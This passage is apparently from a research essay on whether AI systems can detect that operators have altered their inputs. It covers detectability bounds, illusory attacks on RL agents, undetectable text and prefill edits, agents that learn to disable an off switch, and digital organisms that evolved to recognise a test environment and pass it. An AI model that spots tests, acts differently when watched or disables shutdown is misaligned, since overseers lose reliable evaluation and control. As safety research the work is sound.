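Some methods do without the signal. *Temporally Disentangled Representation Learning under Unknown Nonstationarity* (2023) recovers hidden variables from sequences without regime labels by means of a Markov assumption, under which the next regime depends only on the current one. Song, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Temporal Representation Learning with Nonstationary Sparse Transition*, drop that assumption. They prove that a learner can recover which regime held at each time step if, among other conditions,

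- two consecutive observations are enough to determine the regime,
- any two regimes differ by at least one arrow in the causal graph, and
- the learner chooses a model with no more arrows than the true one, averaged over the data.

The proof works because assigning a time step to the wrong regime forces the model to include extra arrows. A related result covers regimes with the same arrows but different functions. However, the requirement that two observations determine the regime is demanding. Interventions like those on the heating plant, where one altered sample shifts the odds only slightly, would violate it.

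An agent could also get around the missing signal by learning in two stages. It could first use its own actions as the signal for learning the hidden variables and their ordinary mechanisms. Later, if a variable it hadn't acted on departed from its predicted value, that would be evidence of an outside intervention on that variable. *Variational Causal Dynamics* (Lei, Schölkopf and Posner, 2022) takes a similar approach. Its model learns hidden variables from labelled regimes, with DCDI-style switches. From a few observations in a new regime, it then infers which mechanisms changed and relearns only those.

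### Few regimes, or very general ones

Newer theoretical work addresses how much sorted data a learner needs when it knows neither the variables nor the targets. *Beyond identifiability* (Lee, Jin and Aragam, 2026) studies images in which each pixel is a weighted sum of hidden variables, without noise. Each intervention holds its targets at zero, so they contribute nothing to the images. The images therefore vary in fewer dimensions, and the learner can count those dimensions.

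If there are three hidden variables and the images vary in two dimensions in each of two regimes, then each intervention held one variable constant. The learner next counts the dimensions that the two regimes share. The interventions had the same target if the regimes share both dimensions, and different targets if they share only one. Such counts over combinations of regimes are enough to reconstruct every set of targets.

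Lee and colleagues require that, for any two variables, one regime silences the first but not the second, and another does the reverse. Under this condition, 4 regimes plus ordinary data can separate 6 variables, and 10 can separate 252. The number of regimes needed grows logarithmically with the number of variables, and no method could improve on that rate even if it observed the variables and knew the targets. With n samples of p pixels, the estimated targets are all correct with probability at least 1 − 1/(pn), if n is large enough for the given mixture. These results are proved mathematically, not shown by experiment. They cover masking better than replacement, because operators who substitute a varying fake value do not remove a dimension.

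Ng and colleagues allow hard or soft interventions on any number of unknown targets, and any smooth, invertible map from hidden variables to pixels. They prove that a learner can recover the whole causal graph and each variable, except that a variable may stay mixed with any direct cause that also directly affects all of that variable's effects. In a chain like the plant's, the radiator has no effects, so its learned version could contain some of its direct cause, the pipe temperature.

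To be this general, the method needs at least 14 sufficiently different regimes for a three-variable chain, and the chain's mechanisms can't all be linear. Ng and colleagues tested it only on simulated systems of three variables.

### Recovery up to relabelling

All of these guarantees hold only up to relabelling. The learner recovers the right set of hidden variables, but in an arbitrary order, without names and usually on an arbitrary scale. It may establish that two interventions both target variable 12, and that variable 12 affects variable 4, without identifying variable 12 as a boiler. Ng and colleagues prove that, when each intervention has a single target, knowing which interventions share a target is equivalent to knowing all the targets up to relabelling.

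That is enough to recognise a repeated intervention and predict its effects. But the learner needs some outside information to connect number 12 with anything it knows about boilers. Lippe and colleagues note that a few labelled samples would be enough to match BISCUIT's switches to the real interactions.

BISCUIT's theorem also leaves open which position of a switch is the default, since a reversed switch fits the data equally well. Lippe and colleagues add a small penalty that favours "off" as the default. If operators intervene only occasionally, a learner could also treat the rarer position as the intervention, as with pooled data.

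### Edits to the image itself

These methods assume that interventions change the hidden variables but not the map from those variables to observations. Lei and colleagues state explicitly that this map is the same in every regime. Operators who paste a patch over part of an image break this assumption, so the guarantees don't apply.

Such an edit may still be easier to find than a change in the scene. In Lee and colleagues' noiseless model, an image of 10,000 pixels with three hidden variables can vary in only three dimensions. If operators paste random values over 100 pixels, the whole image almost certainly stops fitting that pattern, but the other 9,900 pixels still fit. The learner can then locate the patch as it would a faked gauge, by finding the smallest set of pixels whose removal makes the rest fit, without identifying the hidden variables. If operators instead replace the whole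 frame with a genuine one from another day, every pixel fits, and only the neighbouring frames could reveal the change.

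## Interventions that no learner can detect

If operators replace an input with one that fits everything around it, as a genuine frame would, the replacement leaves no evidence for a learner to find. This limit holds for every algorithm because it depends only on how well the best possible test can distinguish the distribution of altered inputs from that of unaltered ones.

### The best possible test

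As before, P is the distribution of the data under the intervention and Q the distribution in ordinary running. A likelihood-ratio test flags the data x when p(x)/q(x) exceeds a threshold. It can make two kinds of error:

- a false alarm, with probability α, when it flags ordinary data
- a miss, with probability β, when it fails to flag altered data

Raising the threshold gives fewer false alarms but more misses. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no other test with the same false alarm rate misses less often, so any limit on this test also applies to every learner.

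Any test reduces the data to a yes or a no. It gives a yes with probability 1 − β for altered data and α for ordinary data. A verdict can't contain more evidence than the data behind it, and *High-Confidence Minimax Testing with Prescribed Errors* (2026) uses this fact to bound the divergence in both directions:

D(P‖Q) ≥ kl(1 − β ‖ α) and D(Q‖P) ≥ kl(1 − α ‖ β),

where kl is the KL divergence between two yes-or-no variables:

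kl(x‖y) = x ln(x/y) + (1 − x) ln((1 − x)/(1 − y))

To keep both error rates at 1%, a learner needs at least 4.5 nats in each direction. In version 1 of the heating plant, where operators set the real pipe temperature, each sample supplies 0.65 nats in one direction and 0.35 in the other. The smaller figure determines the minimum number of samples, so any test needs at least 13 to reach 1%. In version 3, with the carelessly faked display, each sample supplies 2.31 and 0.69 nats, so the minimum is 7.

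A looser bound covers both errors at once. Their sum is at least 1 minus the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any one event. *Minimax optimal testing by classification* (2023) relates this distance to the KL divergence, and *A Regime Theory of Controller Class Selection for LLM Action Decisions* (2026) applies the result to n independent samples:

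α + β ≥ ½ exp(−n × D)

Here D can be the divergence in either direction. For a single sample of version 3, the two error rates must therefore add up to at least 25%.

### When the divergence is zero

If the divergence is zero, the first bound implies that 1 − β equals α. Any test then flags altered and ordinary data equally often, so a test that catches 90% of interventions also raises a false alarm on 90% of ordinary data. *Data-Injection Attacks in Stochastic Control Systems* (2017) gives the corresponding result for control systems, where a change is strictly undetectable if and only if the divergence is zero for observation sequences of every length.

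The same holds for the system's whole history, meaning everything it has received and done. The system's conclusions are a function of that history, perhaps with some randomness of its own. If the history has the same distribution with and without the intervention, so do the conclusions. Greater intelligence doesn't help, because it only gives the system a better function of the same history. More data doesn't help either if the longer history still has the same distribution in both cases.

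A system in this position could still learn how often its operators intervene, for instance from a figure they published. If they fake the pipe gauge in 10% of episodes and leave no evidence, the probability that they faked it in the current episode stays at 10% whatever the gauges show.

### Redrawing the pipe temperature

In the plant, such an intervention is easy to construct. Given the boiler reading a and the radiator reading c, the pipe temperature in ordinary running follows

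B given a and c ~ N((a + c)/2, ½)

The boiler and the radiator are equally informative about the pipe, so the mean lies halfway between their readings. Suppose operators replace the displayed B with a fresh draw from this distribution. If the boiler reads 1 and the radiator reads 2, they would display a value around 1.5. The three displayed readings then have the same joint distribution as before, so the divergence falls from 2.31 nats in version 3 to zero.

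The display has a correlation of 0.75 with the real pipe temperature, but all of that correlation comes from the boiler and the radiator, which the learner can already see. Given those two readings, the display adds no information about the real B. A learner that used the average of A and C instead of the display would have a mean squared error of 0.5. A learner that trusted the display would have an error of 1 and could never discover from the readings that ignoring it was better.

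This intervention also does less damage than a careless one. In version 3, a learner that trusts the display has a mean squared error of 4. No undetectable replacement can raise the error above 2, because the real and displayed temperatures must both follow the distribution above, which has a variance of only ½. A second radiator gauge would reduce the variance to ⅓ and the maximum error to 1.33. Overlapping readings therefore limit how misleading an undetectable replacement can be, and they also make careless ones easier to detect.

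### Illusory changes

Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues (2022), in *Illusory Attacks*, published in its final form in 2024, apply this limit to reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards which actions to take. An adversary alters what a trained agent observes in order to lower its reward. The paper defines two kinds of change:

- An **ε-illusory** change keeps the KL divergence between the agent's altered and ordinary histories to at most ε.
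- A **perfect illusory** change has a divergence of zero, although what really happens to the agent is different.

Their smallest example has a single step. The environment starts in one of two states, with probabilities 1/3 and 2/3, and the agent has to choose the action that suits the state. An agent that sees the true state earns 1 on average. If the adversary always shows it the wrong state, it earns 0. Under a perfect illusory change, the agent earns 1/6.

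These returns follow if the right action gives a reward of 2 in the rarer state and ½ in the more common one, and a wrong action gives nothing. An agent that sees the true state gets an average return of 1/3 × 2 + 2/3 × ½ = 1. If the adversary always swaps the states, every action is wrong, but the agent sees the rarer state in two thirds of episodes instead of one third. To stay undetectable, the adversary must show the rarer state in exactly a third of episodes. The most harmful way to do this is to hide the rarer state whenever it occurs and show it falsely in half of the other episodes. The agent then acts correctly only when it sees the more common state and that state is real, which happens in a third of episodes. Its average return is therefore 1/3 × ½ = 1/6.

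The table adds an intermediate case, in which the agent sees the rarer state half the time.

| What the agent sees | Share of episodes showing the rarer state | Average reward | Evidence per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| The truth | 1/3 | 1 | 0 |
| A perfect illusory change | 1/3 | 1/6 | 0 |
| An intermediate change | 1/2 | 1/12 | 0.06 nats |
| The wrong state every time | 2/3 | 0 | 0.23 nats |

The evidence grows roughly with the square of the adversary's departure from the ordinary frequencies, so a small departure gives the agent little evidence. Even with the complete swap, an agent would need at least 20 episodes to get both error rates down to 1%.

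### What an agent can check over many steps

In longer tasks, the agent can also check whether its observations follow from one another. Franzmeyer and colleagues consider environments in which the agent ordinarily sees the full state, and they break detection down into three questions:

1. Are the observations all possible states of the environment?
2. Does each observation follow the previous one, given the agent's action, with the usual probabilities?
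3. Is that prediction complete, so that still earlier observations add nothing to it?

If the answer to any of these three questions is "no", the agent isn't observing its ordinary environment. If all three answers are "yes", the observations have their ordinary distribution, but the real states and rewards may still differ from what the agent sees.

Some environments allow no perfect illusory change. For example, if an environment always starts in the same state and has no randomness, the agent's actions determine everything it should see, so any false observation will differ from what those actions should produce.

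Another theorem in the paper limits what an agent can conclude even when it detects something. For every way an adversary can alter the observations, there is an unaltered environment with a hidden state that presents the agent with an identical learning problem. The proof constructs this environment by including the adversary's memory and choices in the hidden state. To attribute a change to an operator, the agent therefore needs prior knowledge about which hidden states are plausible and what its operators tend to do.

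### Tests with detectors and people

Franzmeyer and colleagues tested their ideas in four simulated tasks. In CartPole, the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, and in Pendulum it swings a pendulum upright. In HalfCheetah and Hopper, it makes a simulated body run or hop.

The detector was a small neural network trained on ordinary episodes to predict the next observation. It flagged an episode if any prediction was off by more than a threshold, which the researchers set to give about 3% false alarms. Because these environments have no randomness between steps, one impossible transition is conclusive, and the detector doesn't need to add up evidence as CUSUM does.

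They compared illusory changes with an earlier method that limits only the size of each change. Each cell below gives the share of episodes the detector flagged, then the agent's average reward.

| Task | No change | Size-limited change | ε-illusory change | Perfect illusory change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 3.2%; −189 | 97.7%; −1,387 | 4.9%; −1,170 | 3.6%; −1,205 |
| CartPole | 3.1%; 500 | 99.7%; 9 | 3.7%; 9 | 3.1%; 30 |
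| HalfCheetah | 3.1%; 2,595 | 97.1%; −1,644 | 4.7%; −179 | 3.3%; 6 |
| Hopper | 3.4%; 958 | 95.6%; −762 | 3.5%; −158 | 3.2%; 679 |

The detector caught nearly all the size-limited changes, such as those that made the cart in CartPole appear to jump sideways. It flagged illusory changes about as often as it flagged ordinary episodes.

No detector could have done better on the perfect changes, which are undetectable even in principle. The low detection rates for the ε-illusory changes are weaker evidence of undetectability, because those changes can be detected in principle. The network checked only one transition at a time, so it could not detect unusual starting states or patterns across many steps. The adversary had also trained against almost the same measure, since it lost reward whenever an altered observation strayed from the expected next state. A stronger detector might have caught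 many more of these changes.

People did no better at detecting ε-illusory changes. Ten graduate students watched an ordinary video of Pendulum and of CartPole, then judged whether each of 42 short clips showed the same system. They rejected 81% to 83% of the clips with size-limited changes, 32% of those with ε-illusory changes, and 34% of the unaltered ones. However, the study was too small to rule out a modest difference between the last two rates, and the CartPole clips were only 10 frames long. The 34% false alarm rate also shows that the participants did not know the ordinary systems very well.

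### The price of looking natural

In these experiments, requiring changes to look natural weakened the adversary much more in some tasks than in others. The perfect illusory change removed 96% as much reward as the size-limited one in CartPole, but only 16% as much in Hopper. The researchers suspect that Hopper's foot moves much the same way whatever the agent observes. They designed the perfect changes by hand for each task and did not optimise them for damage, so other undetectable changes might do more.

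Control theorists have studied the same trade-off. *Data-Injection Attacks in Stochastic Control Systems* examines how much an attacker can degrade a system's performance at a given level of detectability. *Fundamental Stealthiness-Distortion Tradeoffs in Dynamical Systems under Injection Attacks* (2020) analyses this problem for linear systems with normally distributed noise, again using the KL divergence to measure stealth.

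For events that the system can observe, the first bound in this section gives a simple version of the trade-off. Suppose an event ordinarily happens with probability q, and operators make it certain. A test that flags every occurrence never misses, and its false alarm rate is q, so the divergence must be at least

kl(1 ‖ q) = ln(1/q)

An intervention can be undetectable only if everything the system observes keeps its ordinary frequency. If operators bring about an event that ordinarily happens once in 1,000 episodes, they leave at least 6.9 nats of evidence, however carefully they arrange everything else. For a one-in-a-million event, the minimum is 13.8 nats.

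This bound doesn't cover effects that the system can't observe, such as a pipe's actual temperature when the display shows a false one. How well the system can infer such a hidden quantity depends on how tightly its other readings constrain it.

### What operators would need to know

Operators reach zero divergence only if they reproduce the natural distribution exactly, but small errors take many samples to detect. If they redraw the pipe temperature with a variance of 0.6 instead of 0.5, each sample adds only 0.009 nats of divergence. A learner that allows one false alarm per 1,000 samples then needs about 780 samples to notice, though it will notice eventually. *Resiliency of Nonlinear Control Systems to Stealthy Sensor Attacks* (2022) points out that if the divergence keeps growing linearly over time, the change may become detectable after long enough.

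Operators also need the radiator reading to redraw the pipe temperature, but in a real plant the radiator responds after the pipe, so they would have to display B before they knew C. Suppose they draw B from N(a,1), which is the correct distribution given the boiler alone. The displayed value looks normal until the radiator reading arrives, and the mismatch between the two then gives the learner 0.65 nats of evidence per sample. To prevent this, operators would also have to fake the radiator reading and everything else that depends on the pipe.

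Interventions are harder to hide when the system can act. If it opens a valve, the false readings must change as the real ones would. The perfect illusory changes met this requirement because the adversary had the simulator's rules and could compute what should follow each action. Operators without such rules have to learn them. The system can also vary its actions, and false readings that fit its usual behaviour may not match the real response to an unusual action.

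*Fundamental Limits of Man-in-the-Middle Attack Detection in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats detection as a comparison between how long the party altering the inputs must study the environment to stay hidden and how long the agent must learn to detect the changes. The paper's detector checks for deviations in the agent's estimates of future reward. It needs no explicit model of the environment, yet the paper proves that its learning time is of the same order as that of detectors that have one.

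The limit also assumes that the system has no other source of information that the operators left untouched. Suppose operators redraw the pipe temperature correctly given the boiler and one radiator gauge but forget a second radiator gauge. That gauge supplies about 0.30 nats of evidence per sample, enough to raise an alarm after roughly 23 samples at the same false alarm rate.

The value of a source that an adversary can't alter depends on what it measures. Franzmeyer and colleagues gave CartPole agents some readings that were secure in this way, and trained the agents alongside an adversary so they could learn to rely on them. With secure readings of the pole, agents earned an average reward of 182, compared with 500 in unaltered episodes. With secure readings of the cart, they earned only 16. Without training alongside the adversary, they earned 10 or less in both cases, so an agent may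 have a secure source and not use it.

### How far the limit applies to long text

Nobody has exact rules for what a user will write next, like those the adversary had for CartPole. Estimating the natural distribution from examples instead gets much harder as the number of variables grows. By a standard rate that Franzmeyer and colleagues cite, halving the error of such an estimate takes about 2.4 times as much data for one variable, but 38 times as much for the 17 variables of their largest task. Text has far more structure than that task, though language models make the problem less hopeless than the general rate suggests.

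Longer insertions are also easier to detect. If an inserted passage leaves 0.01 nats of evidence per token, 1,000 tokens supply 10 nats, which typically multiplies the odds of an intervention by about 22,000. The inserted text must fit the rest of the conversation, including the system's own replies. A recorded message from another user may be genuine and still not answer the question the system just asked. Jain (2024) notes in the thesis *Illusory Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents* that each additional time step depends on the entire preceding history, and extends an exact treatment of illusory changes to only two time steps, in a custom environment.

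Operators can sample exactly from one natural distribution, that of the model's own replies. If they replace a reply with a fresh sample from the same model, with the same settings and context, the divergence is zero. This is the textual equivalent of redrawing the pipe temperature. The method is of little use for prefills that the model would rarely write itself, because a one-in-a-million reply leaves at least 13.8 nats of evidence.

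That evidence is available only to a learner that knows how rare the reply is. In practice, operators only have to stay within the errors of the system's own model of the true distribution. Itkin's hallucination detector used less than a quarter of the evidence available to it. Accidental marks, such as odd formatting, can also reveal an intervention even when its content is plausible.

A longer text may not make a small edit easier to detect. Suppose operators change the delivery date in a long contract to another plausible date. The other pages provide no evidence of the change unless something in them depends on that date. For example, if a payment schedule counts from the delivery date, a single subtraction could reveal the change.

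## When training rewards noticing an intervention

Even when an intervention leaves plenty of evidence in a system's inputs, the system will learn to use it only if training favours noticing the intervention. That depends mostly on the system's task and on how the operators compute its score, but also on the learning algorithm.

### What noticing is worth

Suppose a system has to estimate the real pipe temperature in the heating plant, and training penalises its squared error. The display is exact in ordinary running, so the system can repeat it. In version 3, where operators fake the display carelessly, repeating it gives a mean squared error of 4. A system that detects the replacement can instead use the average of the boiler and radiator readings, which lowers the error to 0.5.

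If nobody announces the replacement, the system has to judge from the readings. Let r be the probability that the display is fake, given all three readings. The estimate with the lowest expected squared error is then

estimate = (1 − r) × displayed B + r × (A + C)/2

Training on squared error therefore pushes the system towards computing r, or something functionally equivalent, even though its task doesn't include detecting interventions. Suppose operators fake the display in a tenth of episodes, the boiler reads 1 and the radiator reads 2. If the display shows 1.4, r is about 3% and the best estimate is 1.40. If it shows −1, r is about 96% and the best estimate is 1.39.

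Averaged over all episodes, the errors are:

| What the system does | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Always uses the average of A and C | 0.50 |
| Always repeats the display | 0.40 |
| Always blends the two in the best fixed proportion | 0.25 |
| Blends them according to r | 0.12 |
| Knows about each replacement | 0.05 |

The fixed blend achieves a bit under half of the possible improvement over trusting the display, without any detection. Blending according to r achieves about 80%. So training rewards detection here, but a system could get some of the benefit by discounting every reading slightly.

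The reward also depends on how often operators intervene. If they fake the display once in 1,000 episodes, even knowing about every replacement reduces the average error by only 0.0035, which could easily be too small to notice among a real system's other errors. If they fake it every time, the system can always ignore the display, so it doesn't need to tell the regimes apart.

All this assumes that the operators score the estimate against the real temperature. If they score it against the displayed reading, repeating the display is always right and the system gains nothing by noticing the replacement. A system that noticed and switched to the average of A and C would have an error of 3.5 by that measure, so training would discourage it from acting on what it had noticed.

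### Learning to notice from prediction alone

A score based on displayed readings can still reward noticing if the system has to predict the readings before it sees them. Prediction training commonly uses log loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the system gave to what appeared. A system that predicts A, B and C in turn from the plant's ordinary mechanisms loses an average of 2.31 nats more on each sample of version 3 than one that uses the right distribution. This extra loss is the same KL divergence that measures the average evidence an intervention leaves in each sample. A system can avoid it only on readings that come after it has noticed the intervention.

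In *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (2023), Genewein, Delétang and colleagues tested whether neural networks learn to detect changes from this incentive alone. Each network read sequences of 256 zeros and ones. Each sequence consisted of segments with their own probability of a one, and the boundaries between segments were unmarked. Training minimised only the log loss on predictions of the next digit.

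For two of the switching patterns, the researchers could compare the networks with an exact algorithm that gives the best possible predictions. In one of these patterns, a switch occurs halfway through the sequence with probability ½, then halfway through each half with probability ½, and so on. The exact algorithm weights many possible placements of the switches by their probabilities. The best networks of nearly every type came close to matching it, so they behaved as if they were inferring the hidden switching points. They did not report those points, because they were not trained to.

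When the switches came at regular intervals, the networks learned the schedule and predicted as well as a baseline that was given the location of every switch. Operators who intervene on a fixed schedule could similarly teach a system when interventions will occur, even if the altered inputs look normal.

Genewein and colleagues also prove that a model without memory cannot learn this skill in general, however large it is. The skill is partly specific to the training data. Networks trained on one switching pattern and tested on another performed much like the exact algorithm for the first pattern, and all the networks got worse on sequences longer than those they trained on. The data were very simple, but richer data may make the task easier. Genewein and colleagues note that a single frame of an Atari game is often enough to identify the game.

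Learning algorithms also pick up schedules that nobody intended. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment in which simulated evolution was supposed to produce neural networks that could learn which foods were poisonous. Food and poison always alternated, so the networks that evolved had almost no connections. They ignored the item in front of them and did the opposite of what their last reward suggested. The researchers solved the problem by randomising the order.

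### Agents that must hold a causal model

Training a system to predict rewards it for learning how its inputs vary together. To act well under many different interventions, the system must also learn what causes what. Richens and Everitt prove a strong version of this claim. They consider an agent that observes some variables, makes one decision and receives a reward. The reward depends on the decision and on environment variables that the decision doesn't affect. The agent has a policy for every local intervention on the environment, and for every random mixture of such interventions.

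If all these policies are optimal, in almost every such environment they determine the causal graph and the joint distribution of all the variables that affect the reward, including variables the agent never observes. If the policies are only close to optimal, they determine an approximate model. When the shortfall in reward is small, the errors in the model's probabilities grow in proportion to the shortfall, and the model may miss weak causal links.

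The proof finds the points at which the agent's decision changes. Suppose an agent earns a reward of 1 for correctly guessing whether a valve is open, and the valve is normally open 80% of the time. Operators force it shut with probability q and otherwise leave it alone. The best guess changes from "open" to "shut" when (1 − q) × 0.8 falls below ½, which happens once q exceeds 0.375. Someone who saw only the agent's guesses could find this threshold and calculate the 80% from it. Richens and Everitt show that one can recover the whole causal model from enough of these switching points.

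However, this does not mean that the agent can detect interventions. The theorem concerns a policy for each given intervention, and in the idealised case the agent knows which intervention has occurred. Richens and Everitt acknowledge that adapting to known interventions is "strictly easier" than adapting to unknown ones. They give the example of a doctor who moves to a new ward where the patients have received a certain treatment. To assess the patients' risks, the doctor must know how the treatment affects diseases and how the diseases cause symptoms. The doctor doesn't have to infer the treatment from the symptoms, because the doctor already knows that the patients received it.

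The theorem does cover agents that adapt without this information. An agent that does well without knowing the intervention would also do well if someone announced it, since it could ignore the announcement. The reverse is not true. In the heating plant, version 1, which changes the real pipe temperature, produces the same readings as a suitably faked boiler display. Suppose the task is to estimate the real boiler temperature. An agent that knows which intervention occurred can do as well as possible in both cases:

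- in version 1, it repeats the boiler display, with an error of 0
- with the faked boiler display, it uses half the pipe reading, with an error of 0.5

An agent with the same causal model but no announcement can't tell which policy to use. If it trusts a faked boiler display, its error is 2.

The theorem does establish that the agent has the kind of model that makes localisation much easier. But the agent must still learn in training to check its inputs against that model, and it has no reason to learn this if operators always announce their interventions.

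### Models of the world without interventions

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) gives a related result for agents that can pursue goals with many steps, such as "reach this state, then that one". The agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, for every goal with up to n steps.

To extract a model, the researchers offer the agent a choice of two goals. For example, it can try to make a certain action lead to a certain state at most k times in a series of attempts, or more than k times. The agent's first action reveals which goal it is pursuing. The value of k at which its choice changes gives an estimate of p, the probability that the action leads to that state. The error of the estimate is at most

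√(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For a transition with probability p = 0.5, an agent that handles goals of 101 steps with δ = 0.1 must encode p to within about 0.07.

Richens and colleagues prove, however, that when an agent's goals concern only the next step, even an optimal policy reveals nothing useful about the transition probabilities. Such an agent can therefore do well without a model to check its inputs against. More capable agents may also lack accurate estimates for rare transitions, so they could have trouble telling a rare natural event from an intervention.

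The theorem assumes that the agent is deterministic and sees the full state of its environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions and shows that a smaller set of goals is enough. Agents that choose their actions partly at random must still encode a model, although the estimates extracted from them are less accurate. This brings the result closer to systems whose readings show only part of the world. It still assumes that the rules of the environment stay the same, so it does not show that an agent must recognise when they have changed.

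### A jammed wind gauge

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, describe a case much like version 3. A system answers questions about the weather using one station's reports. The station's wind gauge jams and then always shows "no wind". If the operators check the answers against a different station, the system's best policy after the jam is to ignore the gauge and rely on the other measurements, or on how windy the place usually is.

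Like Richens and Everitt, Friedl and colleagues define an agent as a map from shifts to policies. Their example therefore begins once the system has learned about the jam and doesn't explain how it found out. But the example does show why a system would get more reward by finding out, since one that kept reporting "no wind" would lose reward every time the second station recorded a breeze.

If the operators instead checked the answers against the jammed gauge, "no wind" would always score full marks. Friedl and colleagues prove a more general version of this for evaluators who reward whatever answer they think most likely. If the evaluators make mistakes during training, and the system can learn the pattern of those mistakes, then any system that does as well as possible under every shift will give the answer the evaluators believe. Even an evaluator who makes no mistakes during training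 may produce such a system, if they would make mistakes in other circumstances.

A system that had worked out that the gauge was broken might therefore still report "no wind", so its answers alone would not reliably show whether it had noticed. Because its score would depend on whether the evaluators also knew about the jam, training could reward it for keeping track of what they knew.

### Algorithms that ignore overrides

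Langlois and Everitt show that two reinforcement learning algorithms can respond very differently when a supervisor or a fault overrides the agent's actions, even if both receive the same rewards.

Reinforcement learning usually models the world as a Markov decision process, made up of states, actions, rewards and the probabilities of moving from one state to another. A policy π gives the probability π(a | s) of choosing action a in state s. In a modified-action Markov decision process, the action that takes effect comes from a separate function:

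P_A(a | π, s)

If there are no overrides, the probability that action a is executed in state s equals π(a | s). Otherwise it can depend on the entire policy, as when a supervisor simulates what the agent would do in other states before letting it act in s.

Q-learning, a standard algorithm, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total future reward from taking action a in state s. After each step, it moves the estimate for the action that took effect towards

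reward + γ × (the largest Q(s′, a′) over all actions a′)

where s′ is the next state and γ is a discount on future rewards. The function P_A appears nowhere in this formula. Q-learning credits the reward to the action that took effect, even if the policy chose another, and it assumes that the agent will be free to take the best action next time. Langlois and Everitt prove that it converges to the best action values for a world without overrides, as long as every action keeps taking effect in every state.

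Other algorithms replace the "largest" term or do without the formula altogether:

- **Virtual Sarsa** uses the value of an action drawn from the agent's own policy. It ignores overrides, as Q-learning does.
- **Empirical Sarsa** uses the value of the next action that actually took effect. It accounts for future overrides but not for an override of the current action.
- **Evolution strategies** try out whole policies and favour those that earn the most. They adapt fully to overrides because they assume nothing about how a policy produces its reward.

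The researchers compared the algorithms in three small environments. In the first, the agent chooses between a simulated task and a real one, but one time in ten it gets the task it didn't choose. Doing the task properly earns 0 in simulation and 2 in reality, while exploiting a flaw in the reward earns 1 in simulation and 3 in reality. Before the agent acts in reality, a supervisor simulates its policy. If the simulated agent exploits the flaw, the supervisor aborts the real task and the agent loses 3.

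In the second environment, a supervisor may stop the agent on its way to a goal unless the agent first disables an off switch. In the third, the agent can drink whisky for a small reward, but a random action then replaces its chosen one 90% of the time.

| Algorithm | Oversight task | Average reward there | Disables the off switch? | Drinks the whisky? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and virtual Sarsa | chooses reality, exploits the flaw everywhere | −2.6 | no | yes |
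| Empirical Sarsa | chooses simulation, exploits the flaw everywhere | 0.6 | yes | no |
| Evolution strategies | chooses reality, exploits the flaw only there | 2.7 | yes | no |

An agent that chose reality and always did the task properly would earn 1.8. Q-learning earns far less, but Langlois and Everitt consider it arguably preferable because it makes the flaw in the reward obvious to the supervisor. No algorithm behaved well in both the off-switch and whisky tasks, because the tasks call for opposite responses to overrides and each algorithm either accounted for them or ignored them.

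None of this required an agent to detect a particular override. Evolution strategies use only total rewards, so they can adapt to overrides without detecting them. The agent in the oversight task did behave differently in simulation and in reality, but only because it could see which of the two it was in.

The results don't cover every common algorithm. In a further test, overrides made the agent's least preferred actions the most likely. REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method, learned a different policy from all the other algorithms and received the lowest reward. Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly towards actions that received more reward. Langlois and Everitt leave an exact account of REINFORCE's behaviour to future work. This gap is significant because developers often use policy-gradient methods to train language models.

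### From overridden actions to replaced inputs

Q-learning ignores overrides only because it is trained on the action that took effect. Langlois and Everitt explain that if it were trained on the action it chose, the overrides would become part of how the environment responds to that action, and Q-learning would learn to avoid the whisky.

Input interventions are usually more like this second case, because the system records the displayed reading, not the one it replaced. If a Q-learning agent had to estimate the pipe temperature from the three displays, it would learn which estimate earned the highest average reward for each combination of readings, across both genuine and faked displays. With enough data, it would arrive at the blend weighted by r. So an algorithm that does not adapt to overridden actions may still adapt to replaced inputs.

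Operators could make the system blind to interventions again by keeping the original readings and training on those. Every reading in the training record would then be genuine, so the system would gain nothing by learning to doubt one. This only works for logged interventions during training, and it wouldn't remove what the system had learned about its inputs in other ways.

The timing of the interventions also matters. *Discovering Agents* distinguishes interventions made before an agent settles on its policy, which it can adapt to, from those made afterwards, which it can't. A training process adapts to changes in the world, but a fixed policy generally does not. If operators start faking readings only after training, a fixed policy can use only the checks it has already learned. Those checks may still be quite flexible, since the networks of Genewein and colleagues used their memory to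 respond to new switching points without changing their weights.

### The organisms that stopped replicating

Selection can also produce detection without anything like a causal model. Lehman and colleagues describe an experiment by Charles Ofria with digital organisms, which are small programs that copy themselves, mutate and compete for limited resources. Organisms that performed certain tasks could run their code faster, and so replicate faster. Ofria wanted to study how the organisms evolve to cope with high mutation rates, separately from this advantage, so he tried to block every mutation that sped up replication.

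Whenever a mutation occurred, his system paused and measured the mutant's replication rate in an isolated test environment. It deleted any mutant that replicated faster than its parent. This should have kept replication rates from rising. They stayed constant at first but then began to climb.

Ofria eventually discovered that the test environment always supplied the same inputs. The organisms had evolved to recognise those inputs and stop replicating when they received them. The test therefore measured no replication, and the mutants went back into the population, where they replicated faster than their parents.

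He then drew the test inputs from the same random distribution as those in the normal environment, so that the inputs no longer revealed a test. This helped, but replication rates still rose. Some organisms now performed the speed-giving tasks randomly, only some of the time. An organism that did a task half the time had a 50% chance of getting through the test and could still benefit from the task later. These organisms behaved the same way in both environments, so they were not detecting the test.

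Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking replication rates along each lineage. His system eliminated, in real time, any organism that would otherwise have replicated faster than its ancestors. It no longer relied on a separate test, where an organism might behave differently than it did elsewhere.

The organisms didn't need a model of the experiment to do this. The test inputs were always the same, so a rule as simple as "stop copying when these inputs appear" was enough. Richens and Everitt's agents must hold a causal model because they have to do well under a very wide range of interventions, but Ofria's organisms faced only one. The organisms also solved only the "when" question, since they could recognise a test without working out which inputs the experimenter had changed.

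The conditions were unusually favourable for detection to evolve. The test inputs were always the same, every mutant was tested, and those that failed were deleted. Lehman and colleagues also chose their stories from 90 submissions, looking for surprising results. The case therefore shows that selection alone can produce detection, but it is weak evidence of how often that happens.

### When the best action stays the same

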